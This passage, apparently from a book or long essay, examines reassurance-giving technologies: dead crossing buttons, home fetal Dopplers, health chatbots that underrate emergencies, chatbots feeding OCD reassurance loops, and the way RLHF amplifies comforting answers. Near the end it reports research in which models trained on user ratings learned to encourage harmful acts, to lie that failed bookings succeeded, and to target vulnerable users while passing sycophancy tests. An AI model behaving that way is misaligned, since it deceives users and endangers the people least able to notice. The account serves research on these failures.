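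### Benevolent deception

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, call designs like these "benevolent deception", which they define as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They argue that researchers had focused entirely on eliminating malicious deception, and they analyse benevolent deception using a model from criminology.

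Eytan Adar, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, became interested in the subject when he learned about old telephone exchanges. According to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, the electronic exchanges of the 1960s occasionally misrouted a call. The engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, so they hung up and tried again.

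This makes the company look more reliable and spares callers a puzzling message. They still dial again, as they would have done after an honest message. But they blame themselves for someone else's fault and have no reason to report it, which hardly matters when the glitch is rare but would matter a good deal if the exchange were breaking down.

It is also easy to claim that a device is meant to benefit the user. A landlord who wants fewer phone calls can say he is making his tenants comfortable. To test the claim, we can also ask whether users would still accept the design after learning how it works, and whether it leaves them free to get what they actually wanted some other way. The telephone exchange passes both tests, at least while errors are rare. The disconnected thermostat probably fails the first, judging by how anxious Prather's colleagues were to keep it secret.

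Defenders of crossing buttons say they make people safer. Langer argues that a person who presses is paying attention, while one who is just standing there may miss the change of lights and step out late. There is some evidence that buttons improve compliance. In 2006 Ron Van Houten and colleagues reported that when they installed buttons that lit up or made a sound to confirm the press, more pedestrians pressed them and fewer crossed against the signal. But those buttons worked, so the experiment supports telling people truthfully that the system has registered their request. It provides little evidence about what happens where regular users learn that pressing makes no difference.

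Dead buttons may also make people resentful. In WBEZ's *Mixed Signals* (2016), a Chicago man recalls pressing a button in driving sleet and growing more frustrated as he waited about five minutes. A reader of 99% Invisible described an elderly woman who let go of her walker and struggled to keep her balance as she reached for a button that may have been dead. Another reader, from Stockholm, said the buttons there behave so unpredictably that people either don't press when they need to or run across in front of cars. These are anecdotes, but they describe harms that a count of satisfied pressers would leave out.

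Pedestrians also mistrust buttons that work. Braverman (2006), in *Do walk buttons work?*, quotes a Chicago Tribune reporter who found that many pedestrians refused to press the button because they suspected a trick. In the same article, a state traffic official warned that the walk signal might never come unless someone pressed it. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander had predicted that their dishonest bathroom scale would cause this kind of mistrust.

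Designers can also reassure people by showing them that a system is busy. In 2011 Ryan Buell and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School published five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Some users of the travel site saw a running account of which airlines it was searching while they waited, and others saw only a progress bar. People valued the service more when they could see the work, and sometimes preferred a site that made them wait to one that returned identical results at once. Buell and Norton called this the labour illusion.

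If the site is actually searching, the display gives users some accurate information about what they are getting. But a site that already has its results could run the same animation for thirty seconds, and users couldn't tell. They would lose that time on each search and think more highly of the service.

### Banal deception

A dead button relies on one false belief, which the city could correct with a sticker reading "disconnected", as one 99% Invisible reader suggested. The media scholar Simone Natale describes a kind of deception that such a label would not end. He calls it "banal deception" because it is part of how a technology ordinarily works. Users contribute to it by responding socially to something they know is a machine.

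Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that a chatbot's deception lies in its friendliness and ease of use. Research on deceptive design has mostly looked for visible tricks, such as a misleading button. Typing dots and sympathetic phrasing help people use a chatbot, but also encourage them to treat it as a partner. The researchers point to Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT became his main companion and discouraged him from seeking help. They want audits that follow conversations over time, because a regulator looking at single screenshots would miss a pattern that builds up over months.

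The paper is a short position statement without an experiment, and its idea that users help to deceive themselves should be applied carefully. Narwane and colleagues accept that the idea can sound harsh and that children are less able to resist. The concept is also very broad, and if any warm phrase counts as deception, calling a chatbot deceptive no longer separates good designs from bad ones. But the concept does explain why disclosure has limits. Ruth, the widow with the AI companion, already knows it is software, so telling her again would change little.

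### Home heartbeat monitors in pregnancy

Under the net-effect model, a lift button that does nothing displaces no needed action, because the person pressing it had no better option. A false all-clear, however, can keep someone from ringing a midwife or going to hospital.

Home fetal heart monitors show how that can happen. The user moves a handheld Doppler device over her abdomen, and it turns the movement of blood or the heart into sound. In 2009 these devices cost £20 to £90 in Britain. The Independent's *Baby dies after mother delays seeking medical advice after listening to heartbeat* quotes marketing that called them "one of pregnancy's essentials".

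The article reported on a case that two anaesthetists had just published in the BMJ. In *Dangers of listening to the fetal heart at home*, Chakladar and Adams (2009) described a 34-year-old woman, 38 weeks into her first pregnancy, who had noticed her baby moving less. According to HealthDay, she listened with her monitor over the next two days and believed she could hear the heart. When she could no longer find it, she went to hospital, where a scan showed that the baby had died. Chakladar and Adams assumed she had been hearing her own pulse or blood flowing through the placenta. They accepted that the death may have been unavoidable, but were certain that the monitor had delayed her going to hospital.

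*Caution with home fetal Doppler devices* (Aust, Ankers and Famoriyo, 2009), a letter published three months earlier in the same journal, described a similar delay. A 27-year-old who was 32 weeks pregnant had also noticed fewer movements, listened at home, and reassured herself for two days. The hospital's recording of the baby's heart rate showed reduced variability, a possible sign of distress.

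Aust's patient may well have heard her baby's heart, and better equipment or more practice would not solve the problem this raises. According to a British guideline quoted in *Inside Health 26/2/19 fetal doppler kits* (McCartney, 2019), listening may confirm that a fetus is alive but is unlikely to have any predictive value. A baby in trouble usually still has a heartbeat, so hearing one is poor evidence that the baby is well. The same guideline allows a midwife to listen if the mother asks, because it may reassure her. This carries little risk in the clinic, where the midwife can also ask about the baby's movements, but at home the mother may rely on the sound instead of contacting a professional.

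Several bodies have warned against home use of these devices. The Royal College of Midwives was concerned that they could falsely reassure some women and frighten others who cannot find a heartbeat that is there. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has discouraged over-the-counter use since 2014. In Australia, the Stillbirth Centre of Research Excellence's *Warning* (2023) on the same devices tells women to contact a health professional if the baby's movements slow or stop.

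We can't estimate from two case reports how often this happens, and many parents listen for fun when nothing is wrong. Delay also matters less early in pregnancy, before the baby could survive birth, because doctors can do less with an early warning. The risk is greatest when a woman late in pregnancy uses the monitor because she has noticed a change, which is also when she most wants reassurance.

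### Wearable baby monitors

After the birth, parents can buy a sock or clip that shines light through the baby's skin, estimates pulse and blood oxygen, and sends the readings to a phone. Parents buy these devices partly because they fear sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep.

In 2018 Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia compared two such products with a hospital monitor on 30 infants. The Owlet Smart Sock 2 detected low oxygen inconsistently, and the Baby Vida never detected it. A parent looking at a Baby Vida reading would therefore have seen a reassuring oxygen level whether or not the baby's oxygen was low.

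In October 2021 the FDA sent Owlet a warning letter for selling the Smart Sock without authorisation. The agency held that the sock was a medical device because it measured oxygen and pulse to alert parents to a problem. Owlet stopped selling it in the United States. Two years later the FDA authorised a successor, the Dream Sock, for healthy infants. The authorisation gives parents more reason to trust the readings, but it doesn't mean that the sock prevents sudden death.

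The American Academy of Pediatrics advised in 2022 against using home monitors to reduce the risk of SIDS, because no evidence shows that they do. Putting babies to sleep on their backs, on a firm, flat surface with nothing soft around them, does reduce the risk. The academy also worries that a monitor may make parents complacent about these precautions. That would be displacement, but it is more a concern than a measured effect. If parents take all these precautions and a sock monitor helps them sleep better, it has probably done them good, though its false alarms could instead keep them awake.

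### Symptom checkers and health chatbots

A monitor reports one or two numbers, but a chatbot will answer the worried person's actual question, whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also cites an analysis of Microsoft Copilot conversations in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night.

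OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Doctors had decided beforehand how urgent each case was. In 33 of 64 answers to emergencies (51.6 per cent), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department at once.

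Those 64 answers came from only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one asthma answer, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then played it down. It missed none of the emergencies in 128 answers about four textbook cases (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta). It seems to be weakest with patients who are getting worse but do not yet look like classic emergencies.

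Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the headline figure, which came from a test that made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. They gave the same four emergency vignettes to six other models. With the original wording and format, the models missed the emergency 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might put them, the models missed it 21 per cent of the time if they had to choose a letter and 50 per cent if they could answer freely.

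Every free-text miss was advice to get seen the same day. The scale had no letter for same-day care, so this advice counted as 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if certain signs appeared, which a single letter cannot express. The 51.6 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. Still, telling someone whose inhaler has failed four times to get seen today is less urgent advice than telling them to go now.

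Other tests in 2026 used more cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases from real medical conversations and consultations, and revealed each patient's details in stages. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots on questions about breathing and lung problems.

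| Test | System | Urgent cases | Share given too little urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Asthma and ketoacidosis, 64 answers | 51.6% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Four textbook emergencies, 128 answers | 0% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six other models | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 17%, 21% or 50%, by format |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | Psychiatric emergencies, 415 answers | 5.5% |
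| Hua and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 51 urgent rounds | 15.7%, or 9.8% with a short safety instruction |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 high-risk answers | 8% |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 high-risk answers | 16% |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* | Grok 4.1 | 50 high-risk answers | 22% |

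The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the researchers chose different illnesses and set different thresholds for urgency. Most of the figures for recent general-purpose models fall between about 5 and 20 per cent, but weaker models can do much worse. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open model built for medicine, missed 86.3 per cent of the urgent rounds in Hua and colleagues' test when it had no special instruction.

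Most mistakes, though, overstate how urgent a case is. In the psychiatric test, 763 of 786 wrong answers recommended more urgent care than the case needed. ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency of 64.8 per cent of the cases that people could have managed at home. On this evidence, chatbots more often worry people needlessly than falsely reassure them, which leads to wasted trips and crowded clinics.

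When a chatbot does get an emergency wrong, the user gets little warning. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate their own confidence, and the ratings were high for all 23 emergencies they underrated. Irrelevant good news can also keep a safety message from appearing. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the case of a man with suicidal thoughts, and a message offering crisis support appeared in all 16 answers. When they added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, the message appeared in none.

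Tests that use written cases also leave out how worried people affect the conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, and asked them what a patient in a given scenario should do. When given the full scenario, the models alone chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time on average. People using the same models chose it less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the patient's condition was.

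Part of the trouble was that people left important information out of their first message, as happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Several users also asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", much as the Swiss patient had done. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may get more information from users.

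Hua and colleagues' results suggest that this is still a weakness. When a case did not contain enough information, the 11 models correctly asked for more only 19 per cent of the time, or 33.5 per cent with the short instruction. Usually they recommended a routine appointment instead. Hua and colleagues point out that premature reassurance may stop a person from mentioning the symptom that would have changed the answer.

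Remarks by family or friends can also affect the advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added that family or friends had played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3 per cent of borderline cases, up from 3.3 per cent. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, though nearly all of those made after such a remark stayed within what doctors considered acceptable. The tool may therefore confirm reassurance that a patient has already had from other people.

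Evidence from real patients is more encouraging but much scarcer. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care, as informative reassurance should. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a trial at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The trial had no comparison group, Google's parent company paid for it, and people asking a chatbot at home have no doctor watching.

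Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for studies of these tools in everyday primary care. Four of more than 2,000 records qualified, all of them studies of older symptom checkers that follow fixed rules. The tools underrated the urgency of between 2 and 17.2 per cent of cases. In the Finnish study with the highest figure, the researchers reviewed 21 critical assessments one by one and found that none had put a patient in danger. None of the four studies systematically recorded harm to patients or followed patients over time.

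## When relief leads to more reassurance-seeking

The Swiss patient acted on the answer he was given, so the danger was that it would mislead him. When people ask the same question again and again, relief can strengthen the habit of asking even if every answer is right. Clinicians know this pattern best from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and repeat certain acts (compulsions) to relieve the distress. According to *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026), 2.3 per cent of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives. The pattern also occurs in health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness.

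### How the cycle works

Suppose Daniel, who has OCD, touches a door handle at his gym and wonders whether he could have caught HIV from it. He asks his sister, who says no, and he feels better. An hour later he remembers a cut on his thumb. She didn't know about the cut, so he asks again.

Psychologists explain the growing habit by negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Each time asking ends a doubt, Daniel becomes a little more likely to ask the next time he has one.

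The relief also keeps Daniel from finding out whether his fear is accurate. He expects that if he leaves the question open, disaster will follow or the anxiety will become unbearable. If he left it open for an evening, he would probably find that neither happened. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes the current theory of why such experiences help. The patient keeps the old fear in memory but forms a competing memory of safety, which depends on noticing that what happened differed from what he predicted. His sister's answer ends the uncertainty before Daniel can notice that difference. He may also conclude that he coped only because she answered.

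Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick applied this kind of reasoning to health anxiety in 1986, and Stanley Rachman published a cognitive theory of compulsive checking in 2002. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, cites Rachman for the further claim that reassurance loses its effect with use, so people need more of it to get the same relief.

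The net-effect model covered one signal on one occasion. To extend it to repeated questions, let r be the chance that the doubt returns after an answer and the person asks again. If r stays constant, one worry produces 1/(1−r) questions on average. That is about 1.1 questions when r is 0.1, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If each answer also raises r, as the clinical theory implies, the average is higher. When r is 0.9, a company that asks users to rate each answer would record an average of ten satisfied ratings from one person's recurring worry.

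### Repeated checking and confidence in memory

Checking something yourself can also prolong doubt. In 2003 Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy volunteers operate a virtual gas stove. Some then checked the stove repeatedly, while others repeatedly checked virtual light bulbs. According to *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, repeated checking lowered people's confidence in their memory but left it as accurate as before. *What Checkers Actually Check* adds that the memories became less vivid and detailed. One plausible reason is that the latest check is hard to tell apart from the earlier ones.

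Other researchers have replicated the result with real objects and with mental checks. *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* reports an experiment where people checked either objects or parts of their own bodies. About 95 per cent correctly recalled the last body part they had checked, and repetition made no significant difference to accuracy, so poor recall could not explain any loss of certainty. The effect also seems to work in reverse. When Cuttler and colleagues made people less confident in their memory, those people felt more doubt and stronger urges to check.

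These experiments are the best controlled evidence that part of the cycle is real, since the volunteers had no disorder and checked only because somebody told them to. But checking a stove differs from asking someone a question, so it is an extrapolation to say that asking a chatbot twenty times would similarly weaken a person's trust in their own judgement.

### What a chatbot changes

Daniel's sister goes to bed at eleven, and she gets tired of the question. After he asks a fourth time, she may tell him he is doing it again. Zaboski and colleagues call such obstacles "therapeutic friction", meaning the delay, discomfort and uncertainty that a person's surroundings impose. They say the friction depends on how fast an answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the person's particular fear, what it costs, and how often the person can get it before the source refuses.

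A chatbot can remove all of this friction. It answers within seconds, even at three in the morning, and if the answer leaves a gap, Daniel can rephrase the question until it doesn't. One person in Barkhuff's study said that Google also gave reassurance but didn't go into specifics the way ChatGPT did. Another had started asking ChatGPT instead of friends, and suspected the friends now thought the problem had improved. This makes the habit harder to spot, because the people who might have objected no longer see it.

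Zaboski and colleagues accept that a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would do the same harm. They also point out that products differ and that companies change them without notice. Their account implies that a chatbot that hedges more should do less harm.

### Reports from patients and users

Barkhuff read 100 posts mentioning AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD and judged that 31 described compulsions involving AI. People used chatbots to get reassurance, confess or make decisions, and many asked the forum how to stop. She chose posts by keyword and coded them alone, so her count doesn't show how common this is among people with OCD. Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist who has run an OCD clinic at Stanford, told CrisisTalk that he had begun to see chatbots reinforce patients' existing anxiety, and in some cases perhaps start it.

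*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026), from a Canadian psychiatry department, describes the most detailed case. "Hailey" was a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression whose boss recommended ChatGPT for customer emails in 2024. Over two years, she came to ask it whether her messages sounded aggressive, then revise them and ask "How about now?" She also asked it to predict whether her ex-boyfriend would come back. She knew chatbots flatter people, so she told it not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked whether it was just saying that. She felt more confident in the short term, but over time she became less confident in her own judgement.

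Hailey had sought reassurance from other people long before ChatGPT existed, and one case cannot show that the chatbot made her worse. It is also hard to tell from surveys whether chatbots make people worse. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) found that among patients seeking psychotherapy at a German clinic, those with anxiety disorders used chatbots more, even after adjusting for age and sex. They were also more likely to report that a chatbot had helped them in a crisis. Anxious people may use chatbots more simply because they have more to ask about.

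### Tests of how chatbots respond

Existing controlled tests measure what chatbots write, not what happens to the people who read it. Wang gave each of 360 reassurance-seeking Reddit posts to four models and had GPT-5.4 score the replies.

| Model | Gave too much certainty | Prolonged the discussion | Named the reassurance-seeking pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 91% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 69% | 38% |
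| Qwen-3.6-27B | 98% | 3% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 96% | 1% | 23% |

The first column probably overstates the problem, because GPT-5.4 graded its own answers as well as its competitors', and the label covered some true statements. One user, aged 21, was terrified of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and asked for reassurance that thinking about it could not cause it. GPT-5.4 confirmed that it could not, and this reply was counted as excessive certainty. The last column is stronger evidence. Most of these posts were clear examples of reassurance-seeking, yet even the best model pointed this out in fewer than two replies in five.

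A larger audit, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to play users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour was lowest with the simulated OCD users, and lowest when users mainly wanted reassurance. These results need not contradict Wang, because the other simulated users were manic or psychotic, or wanted help with something risky, and a kind, correct answer to an obsessive question looks harmless by comparison. Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on, though more slowly for OCD than for mania or psychosis.

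Simply repeating a question can make a chatbot sound surer. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 ambiguous social episodes and asked about each one three more times without adding any facts. They scored each interpretation −1, 0 or +1 according to how well it reflected on the user, and multiplied this by 1/3, 2/3 or 1 according to how certain it sounded. Over the four turns, the average rose from 3.8 to 17.7 per cent of the maximum, and from 5.2 to 23.4 per cent when the user had mentioned social anxiety.

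The last message asked for a clearer answer, which would explain some of the rise. But the chatbot answered the same request with less certainty when it didn't have the earlier conversation. So if someone like Hailey asked again, the answer would look like confirmation even though the chatbot had no new information. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) likewise found that absolute reassurance and promises of zero risk were the most common failures in long mental-health dialogues.

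Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on. The case against chatbots here rests on a well-supported theory about reassurance from people and on evidence that chatbots provide something similar.

### When every answer is true

Suppose Daniel asks a chatbot that never makes a factual mistake whether he could have caught HIV from the door handle. It replies that HIV does not spread through touching surfaces. He relaxes, and the answer is useful if he didn't already know this.

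Twenty minutes later he asks about the cut on his thumb, in case there was blood on the handle. The chatbot replies that the risk is still negligible and that health authorities know of nobody infected this way. He then asks whether a case could have gone unrecorded. It replies, correctly, that nobody can rule that out with complete certainty, and he reads that sentence several times. Finally he asks when a test would be reliable. The chatbot says he doesn't need one, but that a laboratory blood test would detect nearly all infections within about six weeks, and he starts to worry about that date too.

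Only the first answer gave Daniel information he needed. The later ones eased his fear for a while, but each gave him a new detail to doubt. He has spent the evening on a question that was already settled, and tomorrow he will avoid the gym or ask again. A fact-checker would still pass all four answers, and a test for sycophancy might too, since none of them flatters Daniel or agrees with his fear.

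More cautious wording would not help much. "Almost certainly not" is more accurate than "no", but it gives someone who can't tolerate a small doubt a reason to ask about the remaining possibility. After the first answer, Daniel needs somebody to notice that he is asking again, and a chatbot that judges each question separately will miss this, however truthful it is. Judged by what he would choose if he understood the cycle, he is losing something he values more than twenty minutes of calm.

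### People who ask once

Most people who look up a symptom are not like Daniel. *Health-Related Internet Use and Cyberchondria in Adolescents* reports that up to 80 per cent of adults look for health information online, and that this can improve their understanding of health. Researchers use "cyberchondria" only for searching that is repeated or excessive, distressing, and persistent despite its bad effects. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a strong correlation between cyberchondria and health anxiety (r = 0.63), but this does not show which causes the other.

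If someone worries because they lack a fact, giving them the fact can end the worry. Asking repeatedly can also help. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) describes its author's use of ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years. An answer could reassure the author and still leave a wish to check again, but the author also came to recognise familiar symptoms more calmly and resumed activities. One of Barkhuff's posters expected disagreement but insisted that AI reassurance always helped to end an OCD spiral.

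Trials of mental health chatbots also count against the idea that talking to a chatbot generally makes anxious people worse. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 18 randomised trials in which chatbots slightly reduced anxiety in the short term but had no substantial effect three months later. Those averages could still hide a minority who got worse, and a course of structured exercises differs from an assistant that answers whatever Daniel types.

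### How therapists respond

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention. Daniel would touch the door handle on purpose and then refrain from washing, checking or asking. When he asks his therapist whether he is safe, she can acknowledge that he is frightened, point out that this is the OCD question again, and decline to answer it. Therapists also coach relatives to respond the same way. The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) contrasts therapists, who set limits to avoid reinforcing the anxiety, with chatbots that keep reassuring at any hour. But refusing every question would be a mistake, and Zaboski and colleagues say that the right amount of friction is a matter of clinical judgement.

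Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, suggests that patients coach their chatbot as they would a relative, by asking it to remember that they have OCD and to withhold reassurance and certainty. This is easy to try, but patients can later delete the instruction or open a different chatbot.

Little research has tested whether chatbots can do the therapist's part in treating OCD. Suhas and colleagues ran a related test with four models and 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients recount the memory and stay with the distress it causes. The models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient felt, but in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They tried to calm the patient or offered false reassurance when the treatment required continuing the exposure. Language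 models did the scoring and no patients took part, but the result fits Wang's finding that chatbots seldom name the pattern.

Chatbots can sometimes do better. One of Barkhuff's posters said ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions and would not give in, while another said it had encouraged compulsions. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, replacing a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one made its later replies less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

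Barkhuff proposes that chatbots stop answering questions that a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. Either rule would interrupt Daniel, but it would also interrupt someone who asks about chest pain again because the pain has got worse, or who is checking a reading because a doctor told them to. A therapist can usually tell these people apart because she knows the patient's history and can ask what has changed.

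## How training on approval makes chatbots comforting

A therapist who declines to answer Daniel's question for the fifth time may annoy him, and if he could rate her reply right then, he would probably rate it poorly. Companies train chatbots partly on ratings like this. Even if people prefer the comforting answer to the careful one only slightly more often than not, training can make a chatbot give the comforting answer almost every time.

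### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. After that, they usually train it on people's preferences, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts how people would choose. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

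Suppose a user writes that he has had a headache for three days and is sure it is only stress. Answer a agrees and tells him to be kind to himself. Answer b grants that it may be stress, but asks about other symptoms and explains when a headache needs a doctor. The most widely used formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, links the rewards r_a and r_b to the chance that a rater prefers a:

P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

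Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the comforting answer, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1, and its reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a small β means heavier training. The best solution has a simple form:

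trained probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained one gives the comforting answer about 98 per cent of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Comforting answers, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
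|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 37% |

With β = 1 and even starting odds, the chatbot gives each answer as often as raters preferred it. With heavier training, it gives the comforting answer almost every time, even though 40 per cent of raters wanted the careful one. If 60 per cent had preferred the careful answer, the same training would have reduced the comforting one to under 2 per cent of responses.

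*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves a general version of this result. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here.) Training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. The effect is small if the original model almost always corrects the user, because training then has few agreeing answers to amplify.

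### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly, and training that reaches the best solution. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training stops before that point, so the 98 per cent figure is not a forecast for a particular chatbot.

The example also has only two answers. Suppose there are ten comforting answers and one careful one, and the original model gives a comforting answer half the time, choosing each of the ten equally often. Nine of them each beat the careful answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. The tenth, which tells the user to ignore any new symptoms, wins only 1 per cent. Comforting answers still win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is below the careful answer's because the tenth loses so badly. Very light training would therefore make comforting answers slightly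 less common. With β = 0.1, however, the tenth answer disappears and the other nine become more common, so comforting answers again reach about 98 per cent. Raters can therefore penalise reckless comfort without reducing the milder kind.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user say they thought the answer was X but weren't sure. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, agreement rose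 on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others.

So training on approval does not push every answer towards comfort. It rewarded correction on most of these questions, but they were factual and had known answers. A rater has much less information for judging the answer when someone asks whether his headache is caused by stress or whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother.

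### Ratings from the people who asked

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They have not tested this, but companies collect such ratings for free through chatbots' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

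Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what training on such ratings might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. In another task, where users could not see that a booking had failed, the model learned to tell them it had succeeded.

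The researchers then arranged for only 2 per cent of users in the therapy-like conversations to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from cues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests of sycophancy, this model scored no worse than before training.

The remedies tested worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but in the booking task, instead of lying when a booking failed, the model began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to spot.

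The researchers chose how their simulated users behaved, so the experiment cannot show how many real people reward bad advice. It does show that a good average rating can hide serious harm to a few users, as the satisfaction survey did in the net-effect model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model flattered people and agreed with them too much. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

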